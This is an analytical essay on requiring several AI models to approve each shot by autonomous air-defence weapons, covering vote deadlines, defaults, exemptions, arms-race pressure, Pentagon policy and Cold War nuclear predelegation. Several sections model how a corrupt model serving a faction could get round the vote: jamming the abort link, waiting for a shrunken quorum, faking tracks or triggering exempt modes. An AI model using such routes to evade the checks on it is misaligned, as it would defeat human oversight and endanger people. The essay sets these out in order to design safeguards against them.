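Voting while the interceptor is in flight prevents a faction of models from hitting a target only if the interceptor needs a quorum's approval to finish the engagement. If it continues unless the other models stop it, the faction can fire and then jam the abort link. However, requiring approval lets an enemy make every interceptor miss by jamming the link. A corrupt model could also empty the ship's launchers by firing at nothing. At one launch every 2 seconds, it would use up 60 missiles in 2 minutes. The ship could prevent this by allowing only two unapproved missiles in the air at a time.

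### A deadline and what happens after it

A deadline on the vote stops one slow model from using up all the time in the engagement. If the ship sets the deadline at 3 seconds, the vote can never take so long that the ship loses its second shot at the supersonic missile. The designer then has to choose whether the weapon fires or holds by default when time runs out.

This choice matters more under unanimity than under a majority. Suppose three faster models each take 1 second on average, with independent, exponentially distributed response times, as in the earlier calculation. Each model then misses a 3-second deadline about 5 per cent of the time. At least two of the three miss it about 0.7 per cent of the time, which leaves a 2-of-3 quorum without enough answers. At least one misses it about 14 per cent of the time, which prevents unanimous approval, so the timeout default would determine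 the outcome under unanimity.

The better default for preventing accidents when a vote times out depends on the mix of friendly and hostile objects in the sky. Suppose one vote in 200 times out and there are 22 friendly candidate targets for every enemy missile, the figure estimated earlier for Iraq in 2003. Over 200 missiles, the votes on one missile and 22 friendly aircraft would time out. Holding by default would let the missile through, while firing by default would mean shooting at the 22 aircraft. In a raid where 90 per cent of the objects are hostile, 200 missiles would come with only about 22 friendly objects. Votes would then time out on one missile and, on average, about 0.1 friendly objects, so firing by default would usually do less harm.

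These figures treat timeouts as accidents. An opponent who knows the default can cause them on purpose:

| Opponent | If the weapon fires by default | If the weapon holds by default |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy with missiles on the way | Gains little from delaying the vote | Can block the defence by delaying enough votes |
| Enemy who wants the defenders to hit their own aircraft | Can cause this by delaying the vote | Gains nothing from delay |
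| Faction that controls one model | Proposes a target, then cuts off the other models | Still needs a quorum |

Firing by default when a model doesn't answer removes the protection against a coup. Corrupting a second model could take a faction years of planning, but disconnecting it might only require cutting a cable. Counting a missing vote as approval has the same effect.

The US Department of Defense chose a version of holding by default in its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced. Under the 2012 text, an unmanned platform with a semi-autonomous weapon must not pick new targets after losing communications, though it may continue against targets an authorised person already selected. The clause deals with lost contact between a weapon and its operator, but the same reasoning applies when a weapon loses contact with the models that have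 to approve its shots.

A ship that is still holding fire when the deadline passes could sound an alarm and release decoys. In the earlier example, each decoy had a 60 per cent chance of diverting a missile. An enemy who jammed the vote would still face a partial defence, and a friendly jet would be in much less danger than if the ship had fired at it.

### A simple check first and a slower review afterwards

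A small program can check almost instantly whether an object is in a corridor reserved for returning aircraft, matches the flight list, or is near where a friendly aircraft disappeared from radar a minute ago. If this program has a veto, the weapon needs two approvals to fire, from the program and from the model that chose the target. The large models examine the shot afterwards and can block further shots if they find a mistake. This removes almost all of the 5-second delay before launch.

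Reviewing a shot after impact gives the models more time than voting in flight and requires no link to the missile. It cannot save the first target, but it could prevent a repeat. TWZ reports that the second jet was about a minute behind the one that the Gettysburg destroyed. The faster large models can finish a vote with high reasoning in 10 to 40 seconds, and they would also have evidence that did not exist before the first shot. Business Insider reports that the second crew sent several mayday calls while the missile was chasing them. If the two launches were close to a minute apart, a review might have blocked the second one, but the published times are too imprecise to be sure.

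The review has to control the firing circuit, since calls to cease fire went unheeded or unheard on the Gettysburg.

In a raid, the reviewers can fall behind. If a ship fires 20 missiles in a minute and each review takes 30 seconds, one set of computers will need 10 minutes to review all 20 shots. The reviewers could start with shots at the objects that looked least like missiles, but they would still be assessing old shots while the ship took new ones. A mistaken refusal could also stop the ship from firing during the raid. To limit that risk, the designer might let one reviewer pause firing in one sector for 10 seconds and require a second reviewer to extend the pause.

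A faction that controls the targeting model could still get a few shots past the simple check, which may be enough to kill a president in an aircraft or a convoy. It would have more trouble fighting for a city, because the reviewers could block the weapon after the first few shots. A secret loyalty is also harder to hide in the simple program than in a trained network, because inspectors can read the program's few hundred lines of explicit rules but can't read a network in the same way. The program's weak point is its data, because anyone who can edit the list of protected places can remove the parliament building.

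### A smaller quorum when time is short

The system could require three models to approve when there is plenty of time, two when there is less, and one in the last few seconds. A base could then check a distant propeller drone carefully and still react to a quadcopter that appears from behind a building. Requiring only one approval would save most of the 5 seconds in the engagements where they matter most.

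An attacker has a lot of control over how much time is left. It can fly lower, launch from closer in, or send a decoy that looks faster than it is. Gopalaswamy and Dant raise this problem with Golden Dome's adjustable automation, asking who decides that a threat has accelerated and what happens once an adversary learns what triggers the change.

If the quorum falls as time runs out, a disloyal model could get a shot approved by waiting. Suppose a friendly drone approaches with 80 seconds of slack, and the system requires approval from two of three models until 5 seconds remain, then from only one. Two honest models refuse the shot and the disloyal one approves it. If the system keeps asking, the disloyal model's approval is enough once 5 seconds remain.

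The designer can prevent this by making refusals final unless new evidence arrives, and by fixing the quorum when the radar first detects the object. But a faction that controls the tracking program can delete the drone's track and report the drone as a new object much closer. If the retired captain's account is right, something similar happened by accident when the Gettysburg lost track of a friendly jet and then detected it again.

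Reducing the quorum may only slightly increase the risk of ordinary accidents. In the earlier calculation with shared mistakes, going from 2 of 3 to a single model raised false engagements only from 0.9 to 1 per cent. Relying on a single model weakens the protection against misuse far more, because that model can fire alone.

A better design keeps the quorum at two and changes the models. Small detectors on separate boards answer in 0.01 to 0.15 seconds, so a shortage of time rarely justifies using only one. The system could choose its voters like this:

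| Slack | Models that vote | Typical voting time |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60 s | Large language models, high reasoning | 10–40 s for the faster ones |
| 10–60 s | Large language models, low reasoning | 1–5 s |
| 0.5–10 s | Small detectors | 0.01–0.15 s |

An attacker could still force a less thorough check by shortening the time available, since a small detector cannot compare a shot with the written rules of engagement. But a faction would have to corrupt two separate detectors before it could fire. Agreement would remain difficult for vehicle defences against rocket-propelled grenades, which have only about 0.15 seconds to decide.

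### Exempting some targets

Lawmakers or commanders could also drop the vote for targets that leave too little time. The most detailed recent proposal for such an exemption concerns human review. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* bases its choice of five seconds mainly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds could not form even a basic picture of what was happening. Drivers' understanding improved with more time up to about seven seconds, but little after that. Separate research found that soldiers became worse at telling friend from foe when position reports were about ten seconds late.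 Five seconds is therefore a compromise, and the organisation presents it as a minimum.

The article also cites the Tornado shootdown, which is a weak example because the crew probably had about a minute to decide. The evidence from drivers is more relevant, though looking up at a road is a different task from judging a radar track.

The minimum would be new in US policy. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Pentagon's directive does not require a person in the loop, although officials often describe it as if it did.

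The research on human attention gives no reason for AI models to wait five seconds. A detector needs less than three seconds to identify an object, and a large model may need thirty. The structure of the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation still applies to AI models, because it makes review the default and requires anyone who wants to remove it to justify the exception. The proposal would let commanders waive the five seconds when a mission requires it, provided Congress receives notice.

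The two requirements can also share the same 5 seconds. If the models vote in 1 second and the person sees their verdicts immediately, the person has 4 seconds to consider them. If the models take more than 2 seconds, the person has all the evidence on the screen for less than the 3-second minimum from the driving studies.

The proposal excludes systems that intercept munitions already in flight. Its examples are Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles from anti-tank weapons, and the guns and missiles that defend bases against rockets and mortar bombs. It also excludes "other inbound intercepts". The organisation reasons that physics sets the time available in these cases, and that the target is a projectile instead of a person or a vehicle.

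The exclusion would probably have covered most of the shootdowns described earlier. In both Patriot losses and on the Gettysburg, the system or its crew had classified the aircraft as an inbound missile, so the five-second minimum would not have applied. The minimum would have applied to the Vincennes, but its captain already had more than three and a half minutes. Congress could write a narrower exclusion than the one in the outline, but it would have the same gap if it still relied on the crew's label.

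### How much an exemption gives away

If a weapon is exempt from the agreement requirement, the requirement no longer protects anything that weapon can hit. This adds very little risk for a system that destroys grenades a few metres from a tank. A faction that controlled it could injure people standing nearby, but could not use it to seize a ministry. Exempting a rapid-fire gun that defends a base against mortar bombs adds more risk, because the gun can also hit aircraft within a few kilometres.

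Exempting long-range interceptors from the vote gives up the most protection, because one corrupt model could then fire them at an airliner or a friendly ship. CSIS lists ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, loitering munitions and aircraft among Patriot's targets. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which promotes missile defence, says the SM-2 has a limited ability to hit surface targets, and the reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) RIM-66 Standard MR* states that every missile in the Standard family had this ability.

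Exempting a type of target from the vote is safer, but only if the faction cannot choose how targets are labelled. Lawmakers could define the exempt targets by measurements that a second radar program checks separately. No fighter or airliner flies at 1.5 kilometres a second, so the weapon could engage an object approaching at that speed without a vote and without endangering ordinary aircraft. The same is true of an object approaching at 850 metres a second just above the waves, where no fighter flies that fast. A subsonic cruise missile at 300 metres a second is harder to tell from a jet, since many jets can match its speed and some can fly nearly as low. It also leaves the ship about 75 seconds of slack, so it hardly needs an exemption. Speed thresholds would not have prevented the second Patriot loss, because a false track can show any speed.

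Defensive exemptions have tended to grow. The 2012 directive exempted supervised autonomous weapons from senior review if they defended bases and vehicles with people in them against sudden or overwhelming attacks and did not select people as targets. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version extended the exemption to weapons that protect unmanned vehicles, again only against equipment. Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in drone warfare, told the outlet that this made it easier to develop an armed robot. If such a robot were sent into enemy territory, firing at almost anything that threatened it there could count as self-defence.

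Jamming can fall outside these rules. The 2012 directive allowed autonomous systems to use some forms of electronic attack against equipment, and the five-second proposal covers only lethal force. Yet a faction that jammed the radios of loyal units for the first hour of a coup might not need to fire at them. An exemption for jamming missile guidance should therefore exclude the frequencies that the country's own forces and emergency services use.

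Even a narrow exemption greatly weakens the agreement requirement if one officer can switch it on at any time. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the United States to limit waivers under the current directive and to be open about its reviews of autonomous weapons. The five-second proposal requires notice to Congress, but its published outline sets no maximum length for a waiver, so a commander could renew one indefinitely.

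Under a concurrence rule, the models could vote to switch to the exempt mode, which could end automatically after 30 minutes. If a base used the mode once a day, its weapons could fire without a vote about 2 per cent of the time. A faction could still wait for that half hour or fake a raid to trigger it, so the vote to start the mode would need evidence from a source that the faction does not control.

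## Whether competition gives armed forces reason to drop the requirement

A force could adopt a concurrence rule, test it thoroughly and still abandon it once a rival fields faster weapons. Researchers have long worried that competition will lead armed forces to drop slow checks, though they mostly mean human approval. The same worry applies to a vote between AI models, but more for some weapons than for others.

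### The argument that speed drives out checks

Horowitz, a political scientist who later helped revise the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that if one country's weapons can find and attack targets at machine speed, its rival may fear losing before it can respond. The rival then has a reason to automate its own decisions or to strike first. Horowitz also thought that limits on autonomy would be hard to verify, because autonomy depends on software, which an observer cannot see from outside.

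Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive, is more concerned with escalation. In his book *Army of None* (2018), he compares automated forces to the trading programs behind the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Exchanges now halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but countries at war have no outside authority that could halt their forces in the same way.

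A concurrence rule could be a weak substitute for that referee. If two automated forces face each other across a border and each answers a shot after 1 second, ten shots take 10 seconds. A 5-second vote before each shot stretches this to a minute, which is still too short for two governments to talk. Refusals would help more than the delay. If the models refuse one shot in ten, independently of the other shots, the chance that all ten go ahead is about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). If only one side votes, five shots need approval and the chance rises to about 59 per cent.

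### The racing model, step by step

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the competitive pressure mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model describes a race to build the first powerful AI, but they say it also applies to other technology races in which finishing first is a large advantage.

In the model, each of n competing teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

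Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, the losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. One of them now considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

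- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

The teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at:

s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, they choose complete safety. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had chosen complete safety, each would still have won half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. Both would therefore gain by promising to keep their precautions, if each could trust the other.

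Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster calculated from their formulas, with μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
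| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams raises the danger in every case, and in this case adding teams does too. A higher μ lowers the danger because capability then decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. At μ = 2, two fully hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities choose complete safety.

The result about information surprised its authors, and *Information Hazards in AI Races* later qualified it. The paper finds that teams compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but may start cutting corners when they discover they are close. It also finds that, under most assumptions, races in which a small lead nearly guarantees victory are at least as dangerous as other races, and usually more so.

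Danger can also restrain a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back together.

### Why the model fits defence badly

In a military version of the model, capability would be the speed of a force's sensors and weapons, and safety would be the time it spends on agreement. But this doesn't fit a ship under missile attack, because the time the ship has to respond after a launch is the same whether the enemy used one AI model or five to approve it.

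In the earlier illustration, a 5-second vote before each shot leaves a ship time to fire only once, rather than twice, at each of four supersonic missiles. This reduces its chance of stopping all four from 85 per cent to 41 per cent.

| | Attacker's models vote before launch | Attacker has no vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ship votes for 5 seconds before each shot | 41% | 41% |
| Ship fires without a vote | 85% | 85% |

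If both sides promised to keep the rule, the ship's chance would stay at 41 per cent. A mutual promise doubles both teams' payoffs in the racing model, but here it would not help the defender unless the vote among the attacker's models prevented the launch.

Faster missiles put more pressure on a defender to drop the vote. With the other assumptions unchanged, a ship facing a missile at 850 metres a second can spend about 3.4 seconds on a vote before it loses its second shot. At 1,000 metres a second the limit is 1.5 seconds, and at 1,100 it is 0.6. Above about 1,180, the ship has no second shot even without a vote, though at 1,200 it still has about 11 seconds to decide on its single shot. The temptation to drop a 5-second vote is therefore strongest at speeds where a second shot is still possible without it, and weaker at higher speeds, where dropping the vote would not restore that shot.

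Larger raids have a similar effect. When ten propeller drones faced one laser, the base had about 3 seconds for each decision. With sixteen drones, the beam alone needs 80 of the 90 seconds, which leaves about 0.1 seconds for each decision. With seventeen, the laser doesn't have enough time to destroy them all. An attacker can take away almost all of the defender's voting time by buying six more drones, which is far easier than redesigning its command system.

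People in the industry often blame the enemy's lack of restraint for the pressure to reduce human oversight. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that panellists on counter-drone defence at a US Air Force conference in September 2026 argued that the military must prepare for enemy AI agents that are fast, reckless and subject to less oversight. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, said people would begin in the loop and eventually end up outside it. The panellists have products to sell, and the comparison with enemy oversight is partly irrelevant, because a drone crosses the last 5 kilometres just as quickly whether the enemy is careful or reckless.

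Officers may still drop a check because they believe the other side has none. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but built up a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The experiment found that opponents' behaviour, early habits and fear of falling behind drove unsafe choices, and that attitudes to risk alone did not explain them. The participants were volunteers in a game rather than air-defence officers, but the fear could easily spread from contests where a rival's speed matters to defences where it doesn't.

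NORAD's call for an automated network that responds in milliseconds has the same weakness. A vote between small detectors takes a few hundredths of a second, which would make no practical difference to a battery with 30 seconds to decide. But a literal requirement to respond in milliseconds would exclude every large language model.

### Where a rival's speed does matter

Two artillery batteries that find each other at the same moment are in a real race. Suppose each takes between 40 and 80 seconds to fire, with every time in that range equally likely, and the first to fire destroys the other. Each wins half the time. If only one of them adds a 5-second vote, its chance of winning falls to 38 per cent, and a 10-second debate cuts it to 28 per cent. If both add the same delay, each again wins half the time, so a mutual promise to accept the delay would work here as the racing model predicts.

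A fast vote reduces the incentive to drop the requirement more easily than a promise does. If the battery's models agree in 0.03 seconds, its chance of firing first is 49.9 per cent, and hardly anyone would give up a useful check to raise that to 50 per cent. A fast vote corresponds to a high μ in the model.

The same logic applies to attacks on mobile missile launchers, except that the deadline depends on when the target moves. If a launcher drives away after 5 minutes, the attacker has 5 minutes to hit it. If the launcher's crew also has to wait for a vote before firing, the launcher stays exposed for longer, which gives the attacker more time.

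Electronic warfare includes both kinds of contest. A jammer protecting an aircraft from a missile in flight is in the same position as the ship. But some radars change their signals to escape jamming, and then each side's speed affects the other. If a radar changes every 10 seconds, and the jammer needs 5 seconds to measure the new signal and 4 to vote on a response, it jams for only 1 second in every 10. If the radar's models also had to vote for 4 seconds before each change, the jammer would get 5 seconds in every 14. (The jammer's side could avoid most of this by approving limits in advance.)

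The racing model probably fits best in the months before a battle, when armed forces choose and test their software. A weapon that uses three AI models needs more testing than a weapon that uses one. If each test takes four weeks and each supplier releases an update every two months, a single test team has twelve weeks of work every two months. Commanders who want the latest software in the field would have a strong reason to use fewer AI models, even if the vote itself takes a hundredth of a second.

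*AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes how short development cycles have become. Developers of Ukraine's Delta battlefield system sent out updates within days while units were fighting, and India deployed an AI air-defence network in 2024 before it had fully written the procedures for using it. If a safeguard requires three rounds of testing, armed forces could drop it before they have ever used it against an enemy missile.

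### Why forces might keep the check anyway

A false engagement mostly harms the side that fired, whereas a disaster in the racing model harms everyone equally. A force that skips its checks loses its own pilots, which gives it a reason to keep them whatever the enemy does. The restrictions placed on Patriot after it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 are one example.

Mistakes can also reduce a force's access to bases. Ruben Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned the defence secretary in a letter of 12 June that an incident involving autonomous weapons could lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights. He added that an enemy might cause such an incident by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry.

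This raises the harm from each false engagement, F in the earlier decision rule. For the candidate targets from the 2003 war, the break-even point was a leaker about 0.9 times as bad as a false engagement. Suppose each shootdown also carries a 5 per cent chance of losing a base, and the country values the base as highly as 20 aircraft. F then doubles, and dropping the check makes sense only if a leaker is at least about 1.8 times as bad as losing one aircraft.

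Allies are also affected by each other's rules for using AI. Kreps reports that NATO members use different confidence thresholds and operating rules for AI. In her example, two allied teams receive the same intelligence, but one fires as soon as the system recommends it and the other waits for human review. They miss their opportunity, duplicate surveillance and waste fuel. She wants allies to standardise what each level of confidence permits, so that high confidence allows immediate action and medium confidence requires human review.

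If an alliance agreed on a quorum, it would be harder for one member to drop the vote quietly. But if only one ally's batteries had to wait for several models to agree, the others might ask it to stop waiting so that they could all keep a common tempo.

Commanders want control, which gives them reason to favour a second opinion but, as with Aegis captains, probably not a veto they cannot override. Lawyers also slow fielding, because they must first consider whether a weapon can distinguish military targets from civilians. A single model that nobody can explain makes their work harder, and a record of which models approved each shot would help them.

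Mistakes cause friendly fire, angry allies and failed legal reviews. A secret loyalty does a force no harm until somebody uses it, so commanders have little practical experience to make them value protection against a coup. A force under time pressure might therefore keep a quick check on identification while letting one program control the firing circuit. If a country wants the vote to protect against misuse, its legislature probably has to require that separately.

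### The Pentagon's directive

The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not mention agreement between models. Its main safeguard is senior review. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. Both groups include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

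Like the 2012 version, this text exempts supervised defences against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from that review, even if the weapon is elsewhere on a network. A saturation attack uses more missiles or drones than the defence can handle at once.

The exemption removes the senior review but leaves testing and legal review in place. It also depends on supervision, which the directive defines as the ability to step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A person watching a ship's defences might be able to do this, but nobody could during a single shot at a rocket-propelled grenade, which leaves about 0.15 seconds. Supervision in that case can only mean being able to switch the system off.

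For weapons that need senior review, a substantial change to the algorithms can trigger a new review. Removing the requirement that models agree would presumably count as such a change, so the review would give the requirement some protection against a hurried commander. The exempt defensive weapons, which face the greatest pressure to drop the requirement, would lack that protection. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for any weapon in an urgent case.

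The text might also support requiring several models to agree, because it calls for anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that unauthorised interference could do, and such a requirement is one possible mechanism. But under its definition, minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", and a designer could cite that line against any voting rule that lets too many missiles through.

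The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* discussed it in July, and public sources don't make clear whether a new text has since replaced the 2023 one. The yearly review would give supporters and opponents of a concurrence rule a regular chance to have one added or removed.

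### Signals from 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 called for adoption at "wartime speed", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind the five-second proposal. The group thinks two administrations have treated AI as a race in which moving slowly is worse than moving before settling questions of safety. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) similarly describes the June memorandum as a decisive shift from cautious governance to fast adoption. That is a fair description of the memorandum's priorities, though it also requires testing and systems that people can monitor and correct.

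On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The command is still a plan. *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (National Law Review) gives 1 October 2027 as the deadline for a pathway to it, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported further guidance on 2 December.

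A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own budget and authority over operational testing. An organisation that wants weapons quickly and also tests them has less reason than an outside tester to insist on a second or third model.

The Pentagon has also hurried approvals for counter-drone weapons. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints the Pentagon's announcement of a memorandum directing officials to treat delay as an operational risk. Legal reviews should generally take 10 days. Officials who refuse a request must record their reasons, and a request that waits more than 30 days goes to the secretary's office. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that in November Hegseth issued a corrected copy of counter-drone guidance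 with the same aim.

These measures shorten the months before a weapon enters service but not the seconds before it fires, and according to the announcement, the rules for operational use stay the same. Guetlein's adjustable setting for Golden Dome is the clearer sign of pressure to fire faster. Still, under these measures, a reviewer who has to justify every refusal within a month may find it easier to approve a drone defence that uses one model than to demand three.

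### Several suppliers and one vote

The June memorandum objects to "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and orders agencies to bring in advanced models from several companies. This could make a concurrence rule easier to adopt, because the Pentagon would already have three models to choose from. But, like the Pentagon's earlier contracts, the memorandum is meant to provide a choice of suppliers and does not require their models to agree. If a unit may use whichever model it prefers, the arrangement is close to a quorum of 1 of 3, in which one model's approval is enough.

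The memorandum also requires that no company be able to prevent the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on. If all the models had to agree, a company could block certain shots on its own by training its model to refuse them. Requiring only a majority therefore fits the policy better, although the Pentagon might object to either rule if the suppliers could change their models after delivery.

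The February 2026 dispute with Anthropic, described earlier, shows how the Pentagon responds to a supplier's limits on autonomous weapons. A US appeals court has since upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, according to a headline listed alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

Requiring several models to agree would not have settled that dispute. Anthropic objected to its model powering fully autonomous weapons, and a weapon that fires when three models agree is still fully autonomous if no person approves the shot. Neither side had proposed a vote between models, but the Pentagon's response suggests that it would accept one only if the government, not the supplier, decided what each model may refuse.

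### Whether rivals could promise to keep it

China, the rival that American planners mention most, has proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that would not settle whether several models must agree before a weapon fires. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would not cover a missile battery with an off switch, however many models it uses.

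A treaty on voting would do the most good where two forces race to fire first at each other, or where their automated systems might escalate together. It would also be very hard to check, because a navy could show inspectors a ship whose models vote before every shot, then change the software an hour after they left. A firing circuit that physically needs two separate signals would be easier to inspect, but inspectors would have to examine a warship's combat system, which no navy is likely to let a rival do. Inspectors can count launchers and measure missiles much more easily, and limits on those would also give defenders more time to vote.

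## What happened to earlier checks when time was short

People faced pressure to drop slow checks before AI existed. In the 1950s the United States stopped requiring the president's permission for each use of a nuclear air-defence weapon. Through several false alarms, it kept its practice of confirming a missile attack with two kinds of sensor. In 2010 it made stockbrokers restore a check that some had skipped to save tiny amounts of time. Each of these checks made somebody wait for a second approval or more evidence when seconds or minutes mattered, though none was a vote between AI models.

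### Nuclear weapons for shooting down bombers

Early anti-aircraft weapons were too inaccurate to hit a fast, high-flying bomber reliably. A small nuclear warhead made up for this by destroying aircraft over a wide area. The US Air Force declared the first of these nuclear weapons, a rocket called Genie, operational on 1 January 1957, and the Army's Nike-Hercules missile followed. By 1961 air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the US nuclear arsenal, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010), which presents declassified documents and the work of historian Christopher Bright.

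In February 1955, when any use of a nuclear weapon needed the US president's explicit permission, a panel led by James Killian, the president of MIT, argued that the period after radar detected a raid would be too short and hectic to get permission and still react. The panel wanted crews to engage bombers far from their targets, with "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". For example, a bomber flying at 250 metres a second covers 15 kilometres a minute, so it would come 150 kilometres closer during a ten-minute search for the president.

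A practice alert in June 1955 gave some support to this worry. The Department of Defense (1956) told President Eisenhower that the alert had revealed possible "serious delays" in a related step, transferring weapons from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the armed forces. The delays could occur even without an attack disrupting the officials' work.

Eisenhower signed the advance authority in April 1956, more than eight months before Genie entered service. He gave up the check before anybody had tried it with these weapons, so there was no record of how often asking permission would have delayed a defence too long. General Earle Partridge, who commanded the continental air defences, told *U.S. News and World Report* in 1957 that he could use any weapon "without reference to anybody" if a hostile aircraft was in the system, and that his staff would probably be "on the phone talking to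 people when the thing went off".

The magazine's headline mentioned a two-hour warning of attack. If commanders could count on that, they had time for many telephone calls, and time was probably less short than the panel had made it sound, at least for a raid that the outer radars detected. A bomber that slipped past those radars would have left much less time, and an attack might have cut the lines to Washington.

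### The limits that remained

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* explains that the advance authority operated through the rules for intercepting aircraft. An official NORAD history describes new rules issued in May 1957, partly because "special weapons" were entering service. Under these rules, an air division commander could declare an aircraft hostile if it lacked a proper flight clearance, presented a clear danger and met one of five conditions. These included carrying enemy markings, heading for the United States through a coastal identification zone, and failing to meet identification standards after an air-defence warning.

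Missile and gun batteries normally worked under "weapons tight", which let them fire only at aircraft that were committing a hostile act or had been identified or declared hostile. Under "weapons free", they could fire at anything they had not identified as friendly. A director at a control centre could order them to hold fire if the division commander had delegated that power, but the order lapsed unless the commander confirmed it immediately. Batteries could therefore resume firing if a telephone line broke, but this endangered any friendly aircraft that the order was meant to protect.

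Canada faced the same bombers but kept a stricter check, so the bombers' speed did not force both countries to adopt the same rule. Only the head of Canada's air-defence command or his deputy could order an attack on an aircraft, unless it committed a hostile act or the sector was under a red warning. American interceptors had to follow these rules over Canada. The two countries later relaxed a separate restriction on when nuclear-armed American interceptors could enter Canada. Entry had required a warning that an attack was probable or imminent, but under a 1959 agreement, described in another NORAD history, the interceptors could enter once NORAD's commander declared a raised state of readiness.

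Eisenhower also extended advance authority beyond air defence. The table shows the position in the early 1960s, based on documents that the National Security Archive obtained.

| Situation | What a senior commander could do without the president |
|---|---|
| Threatening bombers in the upper atmosphere, or submarines at sea about to launch missiles | Use nuclear weapons without consulting him |
| Soviet attack on US forces abroad | Use them against the attacking forces, after making "every effort" to consult him if the commander's own force could survive the delay |
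| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Order an attack on Soviet territory if nobody could reach him (head of Strategic Air Command) |

Eisenhower considered it "a very much less serious matter" to use nuclear weapons against military targets far from civilians. He was more careful with the broader authority to use them, and repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume that authority through an accident or bad information (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). He thought giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", but accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. The authority lasted only until a commander could reach the president or his stand-in, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*. Presidents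 Kennedy and Johnson kept essentially the same instructions.

### Trying to restore the check in 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Joint Chiefs wanted air defences around Florida to use only conventional warheads unless events elsewhere showed that a wider attack was under way. NORAD's commander, General John Gerhart, told them that in most places his Nike-Hercules units had no conventional warheads. An officer in the Joint Chiefs' war room asked about this and learned that it was mostly true. Thirty-four sites had two conventional warheads each, or 68 in total, while the single battalion on its way to Florida had 72.

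The Joint Chiefs could restrict the Florida battalion to conventional warheads because its missiles had them. Elsewhere, the same restriction would have left most batteries with almost nothing to fire. A force that stops requiring a vote between AI models could create a similar problem if it removes the extra computers or lets the second model go out of date. The rule might remain in the manual, but commanders couldn't enforce it in a crisis without disabling the weapon.

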